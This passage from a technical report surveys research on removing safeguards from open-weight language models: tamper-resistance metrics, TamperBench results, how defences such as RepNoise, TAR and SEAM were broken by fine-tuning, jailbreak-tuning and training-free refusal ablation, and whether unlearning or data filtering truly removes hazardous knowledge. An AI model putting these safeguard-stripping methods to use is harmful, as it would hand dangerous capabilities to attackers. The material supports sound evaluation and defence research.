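tamper resistance integral = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt

Here t is the training step and T is the last step. Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The published values are all below 1, which implies that the whole attack counts as one unit of time. The integral is therefore the average of safety times capability over the attack.

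For three invented versions of the Fortran model, let safety be the share of Fortran exercises that the model fails and capability its score in other programming languages:

| | Late collapse | Early collapse | Broken model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety at step 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Safety at step 100 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Safety at step 200 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Safety at step 300 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
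| Safety at step 400 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Safety at step 500 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Capability throughout | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Tamper resistance integral | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The value for late collapse is the area under straight lines joining the safety scores, multiplied by capability. The area is 0.2 × (0.99/2 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.20 + 0.15/2), or 0.684, and multiplying by the capability of 0.70 gives 0.48. A test that used only the scores at the start and end of the attack would rate late and early collapse the same. Multiplying by capability ranks the broken model last, even though it never learns Fortran.

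Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked 11 models this way. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358, and a Llama model defended with TAR came last with 0.145. A Llama 3 model defended with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316. That difference means little, because changing one training setting moved the undefended model's score by 0.022.

A model can have a high integral without any safeguard. An unprotected model that gets half the biology questions wrong and 60% of the general questions right throughout training would score 0.30, slightly more than the 0.297 of the Llama model defended with representation rerouting. The integral also increases the longer a model resists training, but an attacker can keep the most dangerous version that the training produces and discard the rest. The maximum danger reached during training is therefore more informative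 for a release decision than the average.

To find how harmful each attack could make a model, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, put 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights through nine tampering attacks, trying 40 variations of each attack on each model. An automated grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each pair of model and attack, they kept the highest-scoring variation that reduced the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%.

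Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90, too close together for the ranking to mean much. A kind of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on data modelled on jailbreak prompts, was usually the most effective attack. It ranked first on 14 models and averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights and 0.81 for LoRA, so an attacker would lose little by choosing a less specialised method. In smaller trials, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B were as easy to tamper with as the 8-billion-weight models in their families.

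Additional safety training had no consistent effect on how harmful models were after tampering. Post-trained Qwen3 models were usually less harmful than the corresponding base models, while post-trained Llama 3 models were usually more harmful. The base and post-trained Llama models refused about equally often, but the post-trained ones gave more useful answers to harmful requests.

The limit on lost ability keeps out misleading results. Without it, the search turned up a version of Qwen3-8B that looked very harmful but had fallen from 59% to 18% accuracy on the general test. But the limit compares a model only with itself just before the attack, so it doesn't count damage done earlier by a defence. TAR cut the worst-case score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, the clearest improvement among five published defences, even though the defended model's accuracy on the general test was 18% before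 any attack, against about 45% without the defence. TAR therefore looks like one of the better defences on this measure, although it came last under the tamper resistance integral.

Hossain and colleagues also tested how much the attack budget matters. They limited one attack to 64 steps, with harmful material making up 2% of the training data, and tuned a defence called Booster against it. Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no defence in the comparison kept the score below 0.82. Testing only the weaker attack could therefore have made Booster look effective.

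### Claims of durability and what became of them

In 2024 two defences, RepNoise and TAR, seemed to have made safeguards hard to remove. RepNoise trains a model so that its internal activity in response to harmful material is close to random noise. The RepNoise paper reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 training steps, based on tests with 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues repeated the tests on the published models, varying small details.

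An attack's success depends partly on chance, because the order in which the model sees the training examples affects the result. The original tests of RepNoise kept that order fixed. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. In two of the original test's settings, the most successful run left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one. The TAR paper had reported that two attacks failed completely and a third reached about 45% on WMDP biology. With five tries each, all three passed 60% on the same test.

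Attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues made other small changes, such as replacing the original training code with a widely used public library or making the first training steps smaller. Scores also depended on the test format. An early version of TAR scored 25%, no better than guessing, on bare multiple-choice questions, but above 45% when the questions came in the model's usual chat format and the graders read its whole answer.

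TAR's headline result also averaged over all 28 attacks, most of which were variations on the same method. Only two used LoRA, and both broke the defence, as its creators had reported. An attacker would simply use one of those two, but they barely affect the average. If 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two bring it to 60%, the average is 27.5%, which looks like almost complete protection.

Later tests have mostly confirmed the problem. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on a TAR model using five values of one training setting. At one value, the model's biology accuracy rose only from 29% to 31% after 510 steps. At each of the other four, it passed 60% within about 130 steps. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues that found the same discrepancy across the field. Papers that introduce a defence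 often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while independent testers find that the best defences resist several hundred.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, ran the same attack for longer. They tested six defences on four models at three training settings, for a total of 72 runs, and plotted harmfulness and general ability against the number of tokens the attacker had trained on. Every run left the model more harmful than it started, by an average of 0.372 on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale that Hossain and colleagues used. In the most aggressive runs on Llama 3.1, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

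Some attacks made a model more harmful but less capable, which might leave the attacker with nothing useful. In the one combination that held out, a defence called VAA kept the model Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout, but Zephyr's general accuracy before the attack was 42.5% with the defence, compared with 66.4% without it. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, and they point out that they tested attacks only up to a certain length, so VAA might still fail against a longer one. An attacker can decide how long to train after the developer has chosen a defence and released the model.

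All these attacks rely on training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two well-known methods that require no training against two defences, TAR and SEAM. SEAM is designed to make a model break down if someone fine-tunes it for harm. Before the attacks, the protected models mostly answered fewer than 10% of harmful requests. The cheaper attacks raised the figure to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the set of requests. TAR generally held up better than SEAM.

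The highest figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because they count a request as answered if any of up to 96 variations of the attack succeeded. But Kuo and colleagues found that ten variations, chosen on a separate set of requests, achieved 85% of the full result on average. They also trained models to resist the stronger of the two methods, which reduced its success without stopping it. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, adding this training to TAR lowered the method's success rate from 83% to 67%.

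SEAM and TAR were built to make fine-tuning difficult, and a test limited to fine-tuning could show that they did. But the models still contained the harmful knowledge, and an attacker could recover it without training. Making fine-tuning harder does not increase the effort an attacker needs if an easier method still works.

### What an expensive attack establishes

A measured recovery cost is an upper limit on the least an attacker would have to spend. If the cheapest successful attack in a test costs $100,000, nobody needs to spend more than that, but an untested attack might cost only $50. If every attack fails, the test sets no upper limit.

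A developer would need a proof to show that every attack is expensive, and the existing mathematical results are discouraging. Rosati and colleagues built a defence, called convergence-rate control, that provably slows ordinary training without changing the model's behaviour. They also proved that an attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training by enlarging the model, and that the extra size needed grows only in proportion to the model's original size. The same limit applies to a broad class of defences that work by slowing training.

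A safeguard that resists only some attacks can still be useful. Qi and colleagues note that it may keep ordinary users from removing protections by accident. It may also stop people who can follow a published recipe but cannot adapt one, at least until someone more skilled shares a modified model.

Qi and colleagues ask developers to state which attackers a safeguard is meant to stop, much as a safe's rating does. For a better-protected version of the Fortran model, a developer might report that the score stayed below 30% in two test formats after 40 attempts each at prompting, refusal ablation and fine-tuning on up to 1,000 examples. Anyone deciding whether to rely on that result could see that the developer had not tested fine-tuning on 10,000 examples.

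## Knowledge that is hidden and knowledge that is absent

When an attacker can undo a safeguard in a few training steps, the safeguard probably hid the model's knowledge rather than removing it. Hidden knowledge is still in the weights, though the model does not produce it when asked, while absent knowledge is not in the weights. Fine-tuning on the removed material can raise a model's score in either case, so a higher score alone does not show whether the knowledge was hidden or absent.

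### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test that avoids this problem. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949 and that the training data gave that year instead. The model would have learned a different date, so its weights would be slightly different. If unlearning truly removes the date, nobody could tell from the remaining weights which year the model had learned. In symbols:

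I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer, θ is the model's weights after training, and U is the unlearning process. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It is zero when the unlearned weights reveal nothing about the answer. The definition suits only facts that can't be deduced from a model's other knowledge.

Checking this directly would mean training the model again in a world with different facts, so Deeb and Roger estimate it instead. They apply unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, split the facts at random into two groups, retrain the model on one group, and test it on the other. The retraining doesn't include the second group, so if the model can answer questions about those facts, they must still have been in the weights. Retraining on some facts can bring back the others because unlearning tends to suppress a whole subject at once,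 and a model that starts answering some questions on the subject again often starts answering the rest.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B. Three sets of questions covered things the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each test used 628 questions for retraining and held back 157. Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to make the correct text less likely while preserving its other knowledge. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disrupts the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject. The third method trains the model on wrong answers.

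They measured the result as a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on held-back facts after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model on the same facts after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, provided that unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. If the original model scored 80%, for example, the unlearned one would score at least 70% after retraining. Guessing among four answers would give 25% accuracy, which is a recovery rate of only 31% in this example. Retraining still brought back most of the years when RMU was applied strongly enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%.

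Deeb and Roger also invented names and birth years to ensure that the facts were unrelated. A model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2% on the held-back birthdays after retraining on the others, so the retraining taught it little about them. They then fine-tuned a model on all the birthdays and tried to make it unlearn them. This time the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, which is close to guessing, but it stayed high for RMU. Facts learned in fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, and researchers who test an unlearning method on facts they planted by fine-tuning may overestimate how well it would work on facts from pretraining.

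A low recovery rate does not prove that the facts are gone. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some might not recover the others. To check whether the test works when facts are hidden more selectively, Deeb and Roger built a model that concealed particular birthdays but still gave others. Retraining raised its accuracy on the concealed birthdays from 35% to 83%. The test has a more serious limitation for skills, because practising one programming exercise makes a model better at the next, so nobody can divide a skill into unrelated pieces and hold some back for testing.

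Later experiments recovered knowledge without teaching the model anything about the subject. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and another unlearning method on WMDP and their own biology questions. Training on unrelated data restored almost all of the lost performance. In some cases, rephrasing the question or putting five worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy more than tenfold. Unrelated data cannot supply missing biology, so these results are even harder to explain as relearning.

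### Removing a skill from a finished model

In November 2026, Proud and Fram, two researchers at the AI company Reflection, tested whether any existing method could remove a capability from a finished model thoroughly enough to protect an open-weight release. Their paper, *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, required the removal to survive fine-tuning and refusal ablation, hold up in every question format, and leave neighbouring skills intact. They used harmless stand-ins, such as geography, film directors and the programming language Perl, in models with between 67 million and 8 billion weights. No method met all the requirements.

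In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and it refused all 159 in the test. The model still had the knowledge, however, and the researchers could recover it without further training. They had a much smaller model generate possible answers, then asked the defended model about each one, for instance whether Ottawa is the capital of Canada. They chose the candidate for which the defended model most strongly favoured "yes" over "no". When the correct answer was among the candidates, this method found it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the undefended model.

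This experiment is better evidence of what the defended model's weights contain than of what an attacker could gain from them. Across all 159 questions, the defended model's choices were right 83.7% of the time, while a majority vote among the small model's own suggestions was right 85.2% of the time, so an attacker would have gained nothing by using the defended model.

Results for RMU differed between formats in the same way. The deepest edits reduced the models' accuracy at picking the correct completion of a sentence to between 47% and 60%. But comparing the probability of "yes" for each candidate still identified the correct answer to every question in all eight runs.

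Proud and Fram tested Qwen3-8B's Perl ability by running the programs it wrote and checking whether they worked. Unlearning that edited all 36 layers was hard to control. In one run, the share of problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. In another five runs, three damaged the model's ability in Bash, a related language, before reaching the target for Perl.

Editing a single layer worked more smoothly. In all five runs, the model lost about half of its Perl ability while Python, Bash and general text stayed within the limits Proud and Fram set. Fine-tuning on eight examples then restored at least half of the loss every time. Eight examples are very unlikely to teach a model a programming language, so the edit must have left much of the skill intact. It is uncertain how much, because some of the recovery could have come from the model's knowledge of similar languages,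 and the study did not include a model that had never seen Perl for comparison.

Small changes to a model's weights can also disappear when a developer saves the model for release, because training software usually stores weights more precisely than the published files do. In a common lower-precision format, the available values near 0.0123 are about 0.000061 apart. If unlearning changes a weight of that size by 0.00001, rounding undoes the change, but a change of 0.0001 survives. In two of Proud and Fram's Perl experiments, unlearning made correct programs less likely, but the effect was between 2.3 and 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies than in the versions still in training. A developer that tested only the training version would overestimate how much it had removed.

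Rounding a model's weights to lower precision can weaken an attack in the same way. The gentlest attack on a model whose knowledge of Perl had been removed lost 82% of its gains after rounding. More forceful attacks kept almost all of theirs, so rounding does not protect a model. Evaluators need to test the model at the precision people will use.

Proud and Fram also tried to find the specific weights or internal features behind a piece of knowledge and remove only those. None of the four approaches clearly beat untargeted editing. One lowered accuracy on questions about film directors from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it began to damage related facts about films.

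They conclude that unlearning applied to a finished model is not currently enough on its own to support a safety case for an open-weight release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Their experiments were small and partly exploratory, and knowledge of a dangerous specialist topic might be easier to remove cleanly than knowledge of a programming language. But because these methods failed even on film directors and Perl, a developer relying on unlearning would have to show why it would work for their model.

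### Leaving the knowledge out of training

A developer can filter knowledge out of the training data instead of removing it from a finished model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered data, and the others on data from which the researchers had removed documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list of warning words, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a trained classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. This filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

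O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP's biology questions. A model can score 46% on these questions by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no clear loss on subjects other than biology.

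The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that reroutes a model's internal activity on harmful material. It left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, because those models had little hidden knowledge for unrelated training to uncover.

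This seems to conflict with Rosati and colleagues' finding that a filtered model and an unfiltered one needed similar numbers of steps to get 60% of their training questions right. But a model can reach that score by memorising the questions. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific documents and tested on separate questions, which better indicates whether the model has learned the subject.

Resisting 10,000 steps is modest in absolute terms, because the attack took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training material to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble than these relatively harmless stand-ins. It is unknown how much of that material an attacker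 would need.

Filtering does not stop a model from using material in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well with the summary because they had learned to read and reason about scientific text, even though they lacked these particular facts. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the summary with each question. An attacker may gain little in practice when the supplied document already contains the answer, because they could read it themselves.

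### Counting removal in extra computation

A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents can miss short passages in otherwise harmless text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for unsafe knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. One version of the filter let the model read the medical tokens but not learn to predict them. A stricter version replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

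Rathi and Radford express the effect as a compute slowdown. They measure how well a filtered model predicts medical text, then estimate how much computation an unfiltered model needs to predict it equally well:

compute slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs to match it on the removed subject

Suppose a filtered model trains for 7,000 hours on one chip, and an unfiltered model needs one hour on that chip to predict medical text equally well. The slowdown is then 7,000. For the largest models, Rathi and Radford measured a slowdown of more than 7,000 when they replaced the medical tokens and about 30 when they removed whole documents. The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering.

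A slowdown of 7,000 does not mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much computation to restore the knowledge. It describes how little medicine a model learns from data with the medicine taken out, and an attacker would train the released model on medical text. Rathi and Radford tested this separately by fine-tuning their models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. They compared the number of tokens needed with the number for a model unlearned with RMU:

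| Protection | Tokens needed to catch up, relative to RMU | If RMU needed 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 1 | 10 million |
| Whole documents removed | 1.5 | 15 million |
| Medical tokens visible but not learned | 3 | 30 million |
| Medical tokens replaced | 13 | 130 million |

The last column is an invented example. Because the models are the same size, 13 times as many tokens means about 13 times as much computation. The figure of 13 is more relevant to a release decision than 7,000, and far less impressive. It also depends on the comparison with RMU, which is a weak defence against fine-tuning, so 13 times as much computation may still be a small amount.

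In this experiment, a model did not need to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it, although some researchers had worried that it would. After refusal training, the 1.8-billion-weight model that had medical tokens replaced in its training data refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model that had whole documents removed from its training data did less well, and it often refused ordinary requests too.

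Rathi and Radford base their slowdown measure partly on work by Shilov and colleagues (2025), who study gradient routing. During training, this technique steers what the model learns about a chosen subject into a separate group of weights, which the developer can delete before release. In principle it tolerates imperfect labels better than filtering does, because what the model learns from unlabelled material on the subject may end up in the same weights. Proud and Fram suggest trying a similar approach, since the methods they tested could not find a clean boundary in a fully trained model.

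Even when knowledge is absent, unlearning methods do not necessarily stop a model from acquiring it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a model that had not trained on facts about 20 authors. The researchers applied four unlearning methods using some of those facts, then trained the model on others. With RMU, one of the four methods, this training raised a score for how readily the model produced the facts from 0.032 to 0.257, so the low initial score was a poor guide to how much the model could learn.

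Li and colleagues proposed a defence that finds the parts of the network most involved in learning the subject and pushes them into a state where training barely changes them. The defence resisted later training better than the unlearning methods they compared it with. But Rosati and colleagues proved that an informed attacker can bypass many defences that slow training, possibly including this one.

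### Why hacking is harder to filter out than specialist facts

Moonshot filtered the training data of a leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to make it worse at hacking. In the company's own test of exploiting flaws in real software, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

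Filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, K3. The unfiltered version had scored 57.2 percentage points higher than K3, and filtering removed 9.5 points of that gain, about a sixth. An attacker might recover those points by fine-tuning the released model on security material, but has little need to, because it already solves four-fifths of the tasks.

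The comparison is unusually informative because the company also tested a version without the filtering. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that hacking ability rose steadily as Moonshot trained the model further after pretraining. Moonshot traced the increase to security material in its general data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Each task in the hacking test was demanding. The model received a program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw well enough to run code of its choice.

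Moonshot also filtered less thoroughly than *Deep Ignorance* did. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so filtering the later training data could not remove what K3 had already learned. A model trained from scratch without security material might have scored lower than 81%, though K3.1 Pro's result gives reason to doubt that the score would have been close to zero.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. For example, few documents mention the year a little-known laboratory opened, and a model can't deduce it from the rest of what it has read, so removing those documents removes the fact. Filtering works less well on general tendencies, such as producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests, because these don't depend on precise facts.

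The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Casper and colleagues find that filtering has worked when developers removed material on a whole field of science or engineering, but has not worked for some narrower scientific topics. They suggest the results may depend on how developers filter, and they leave open whether filtering can limit abilities as closely connected as attacking and defending computer systems.

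Exploiting a software flaw requires many of the same abilities as ordinary programming. A model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program will do with an unusual input, write a test, and use the error message to improve its next attempt. It can learn all of this from programs and bug reports that never mention an attack. Removing hacking guides from the training data takes away some shortcuts and examples, but a capable model can work out much of what they teach. To remove the remaining ability, the developer would have to filter out the programming material that makes the model useful.

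## Task complexity: ease measured as the length of a program

Counts of examples, training steps and tokens measure only attacks that train a model. To settle a dispute about what post-training does to a model, Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed measuring the length, in bits, of a program that performs a task with the model's help. This measure also covers attacks that work through the prompt.

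In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is disputed. It holds that a language model acquires almost all its knowledge and skills in pretraining, and that post-training mostly teaches it which format to answer in. Supporters had offered very different kinds of evidence. Some turned a base model into a good assistant with 1,000 examples, some retrained less than 1% of the weights, and some changed only the prompt. Since nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, it was hard to tell whether these results supported the same claim.

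### The shortest program that prints a string

The measure builds on Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin described independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of characters is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Take a string that repeats "01" 500 times. It has 1,000 digits, but one short line of Python prints it:

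print("01"*500)

The line has 15 characters, or 120 bits at eight bits each. Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The result will almost certainly have no pattern to exploit, so a program that prints it has to contain the tosses themselves, about 1,000 bits. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 binary digits but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, and each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program that short.

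The exact figure depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A program written in one language can run in another with an interpreter placed before it, and the interpreter's length is the same for every string.

### From strings to tasks

Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single string, but a task such as writing Fortran involves requests that vary without limit. A program that handles 90% of them may be far shorter than one that handles them all. Algorithmic rate-distortion theory, an older extension of Kolmogorov's idea, allows approximate answers but still deals with one fixed target. Vergara-Browne and colleagues extend it to a whole range of inputs.

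They define a task T by its possible inputs, its possible outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs, and a scoring function S. For the invented Fortran test, the inputs are requests for programs and the outputs are pieces of text. The distribution gives the chance that each request comes up, and S is 1 if the code works and 0 if it doesn't. The score of a program P is its average result:

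score(P) = average of S(x, P(x)) over inputs x drawn from p

Task complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score δ:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

Here the program has to be self-contained. To solve 90% of school maths problems, it would need to include whatever it takes to read English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. Conditional task complexity lets the program use a model's weights θ at no cost:

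C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

P_θ is the program P with the weights as an extra input. The first quantity minus the second is the information the model contains about the task.

A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, that is, if some program of at most b bits brings it to the score δ. If a 9,000-bit program gets the refusing Fortran model to 80%, the model is (9,000, 80%)-adaptable to Fortran. It is also (20,000, 80%)-adaptable and (9,000, 70%)-adaptable, because allowing a longer program or accepting a lower score can't make the task harder. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that for many tasks that are complex without the model, a small b is enough for a high δ. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide how small b or how high δ must be, so they report the whole curve of score against program length.

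Without a target score, the two sides of the dispute had been arguing about different things. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx) found that performance on skills such as maths and coding keeps improving as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, which looked like evidence against the hypothesis. But the last few points can take most of the effort, as with recovery cost. With the 4,358-bit program mentioned earlier, Olmo3-32B scored 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as many, and the longest programs hardly improved on that.

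### How to estimate the length

No procedure can find the shortest program in every case, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues look for short programs that work. The length of any such program is an upper limit on the conditional complexity. They write the programs in Python and treat every Python library as part of the machine. A program's length is therefore the size of its script plus the size of any data or weight files it loads.

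They acknowledge that this rule could be abused, because someone could move the whole program into a library and leave it out of the length. They did not do this, and the most specialised library they used compresses text with a language model. Anyone applying the measure to unsafe tasks would have to decide whether published attack tools count as libraries, since libraries add nothing to the length.

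The programs differ in what they store:

- A prompting program stores a compressed prompt and puts it in front of each question. The prompt contains worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task.
- A data program stores compressed training examples. When it runs, it fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions. The experiments used between eight examples and the full training set.
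- An adapter program stores the finished weights of a LoRA adapter. A variant called Bayesian-LoRA also learns how many numbers each layer needs and how precisely to store them.

The model itself compresses the prompts and examples. If it gives the next token a probability p, a technique called arithmetic coding can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so text that the model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. For example, a token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten.

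*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why stored data can take the place of stored weights. In its example, Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and have agreed on a training procedure. Both have the questions in a training set, but only Alice has the answers. She encodes the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it to Bob. Both train their copies on it, and she encodes the second answer using the updated model. When she has sent every answer, Bob has the same trained model as Alice without having received any weights. The length of the message in bits is the sum of −log₂ p over all the answers, where p is the probability the model gave each answer just before training on it. A data program works in much the same way, except that it has to store the questions too. To save time, Vergara-Browne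 and colleagues added up these log-probabilities instead of compressing the data.

This way of counting bits explains why the two Fortran models needed such different amounts. If the refusing model can store its 300 examples at an average of 20 bits each, the examples take 6,000 bits, and a 2,800-bit script brings the program to 8,800 bits. Most of the bits for the examples would go to the start of the first few answers, where the model gives a refusal a high probability. Once the code has begun, a model trained on Fortran can predict much of what follows. The filtered model, which was trained without Fortran, might need 200,000 examples at 100 bits each, or 20 million bits.

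Adapters are easier to cost, at 16 bits for every number they contain. A rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest kind, stores one column and one row for each weight matrix that it changes. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, that makes 8,192 numbers:

(4,096 + 4,096) × 16 = 131,072 bits = 16 kilobytes

Storing a new copy of the whole matrix would take 2,048 times as much.

Even so, 16 bits per number is probably too many. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters to memorise sequences of 64 tokens. They chose each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a sequence carries 704 bits. If the model with its adapter can encode a sequence in 300 bits, the adapter must hold the other 404. Measured this way, adapters held between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained number. Rank-1 adapters were at the low end, with about 2.4 on a small test model. At that rate, the 8,192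 numbers in the example could hold about 20,000 bits, less than a sixth of the 131,072 counted at 16 bits each.

Most of the length of the shortest programs is Python. The scripts alone take between 2,080 and 8,376 bits, and the one for prompting takes 3,704. If the 4,358-bit maths program used a prompt, as most of the shortest programs did, the prompt took only 654 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the characters of the script as written, so even a longer variable name adds to the total. A different choice of language or libraries could add or remove thousands of bits. A difference of a few hundred bits between two models therefore means little, but these choices would not explain a difference between thousands and millions.

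### Results for Olmo3 and SmolLM3

The experiments used SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. Both developers had published their training data as well as their weights. In most tests, Vergara-Browne and colleagues used each model as it was after the first and largest stage of pretraining. Besides GSM8K, they tested translation from English to French and the ability to follow instructions that a computer can check, such as avoiding commas. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

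| Pretrained model and task | Score reached | Length of program |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, translation | 34.4 BLEU, up from 22.6 | 3,992 bits |
| Olmo3-32B, maths | 72.2% | 4,358 bits |
| Olmo3-32B, maths | 78.4% | about 1.2 million bits |
| Olmo3-7B, maths | 67.6%, its best | 5 million bits |
| Olmo3-7B, instructions | 68.5%, its best | 25 million bits |
| SmolLM3, maths | 58.4%, its best | 50 billion bits |

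The last figure is about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, because the best program stored a complete retrained copy of the model. The true complexity is almost certainly much lower. The retrained weights came from fine-tuning on the maths training set, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues put at about 30 million bits. A program that stored this data and repeated the training should reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length, provided that the training is exactly repeatable.

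Prompts gave the best scores among the shortest programs, compressed training data among those of middle length, and adapters among the longest. An evaluator who tried only adapters would therefore have missed the shortest ways of adapting these models. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried a hybrid that stored a few batches of training data along with numbers setting how strongly each batch should change each layer, but it did not improve on the other methods. They could not tell whether their curve was already close to the true minimum or the hybrid was a poor idea.

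Measuring changes to a model in bits altered how two earlier results looked. In 2024, Liu and colleagues showed that the change fine-tuning makes to a model can be compressed to about one bit per weight. For SmolLM3, that is still 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the maths training set. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that training only a model's output layer was not enough for maths, and concluded that learning to reason is not superficial. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues added that method to their comparison on Olmo3-7B, its programs were neither short nor accurate. Chen and colleagues had therefore shown that one small change fails, but not that all small changes do, since others that take fewer bits succeed.

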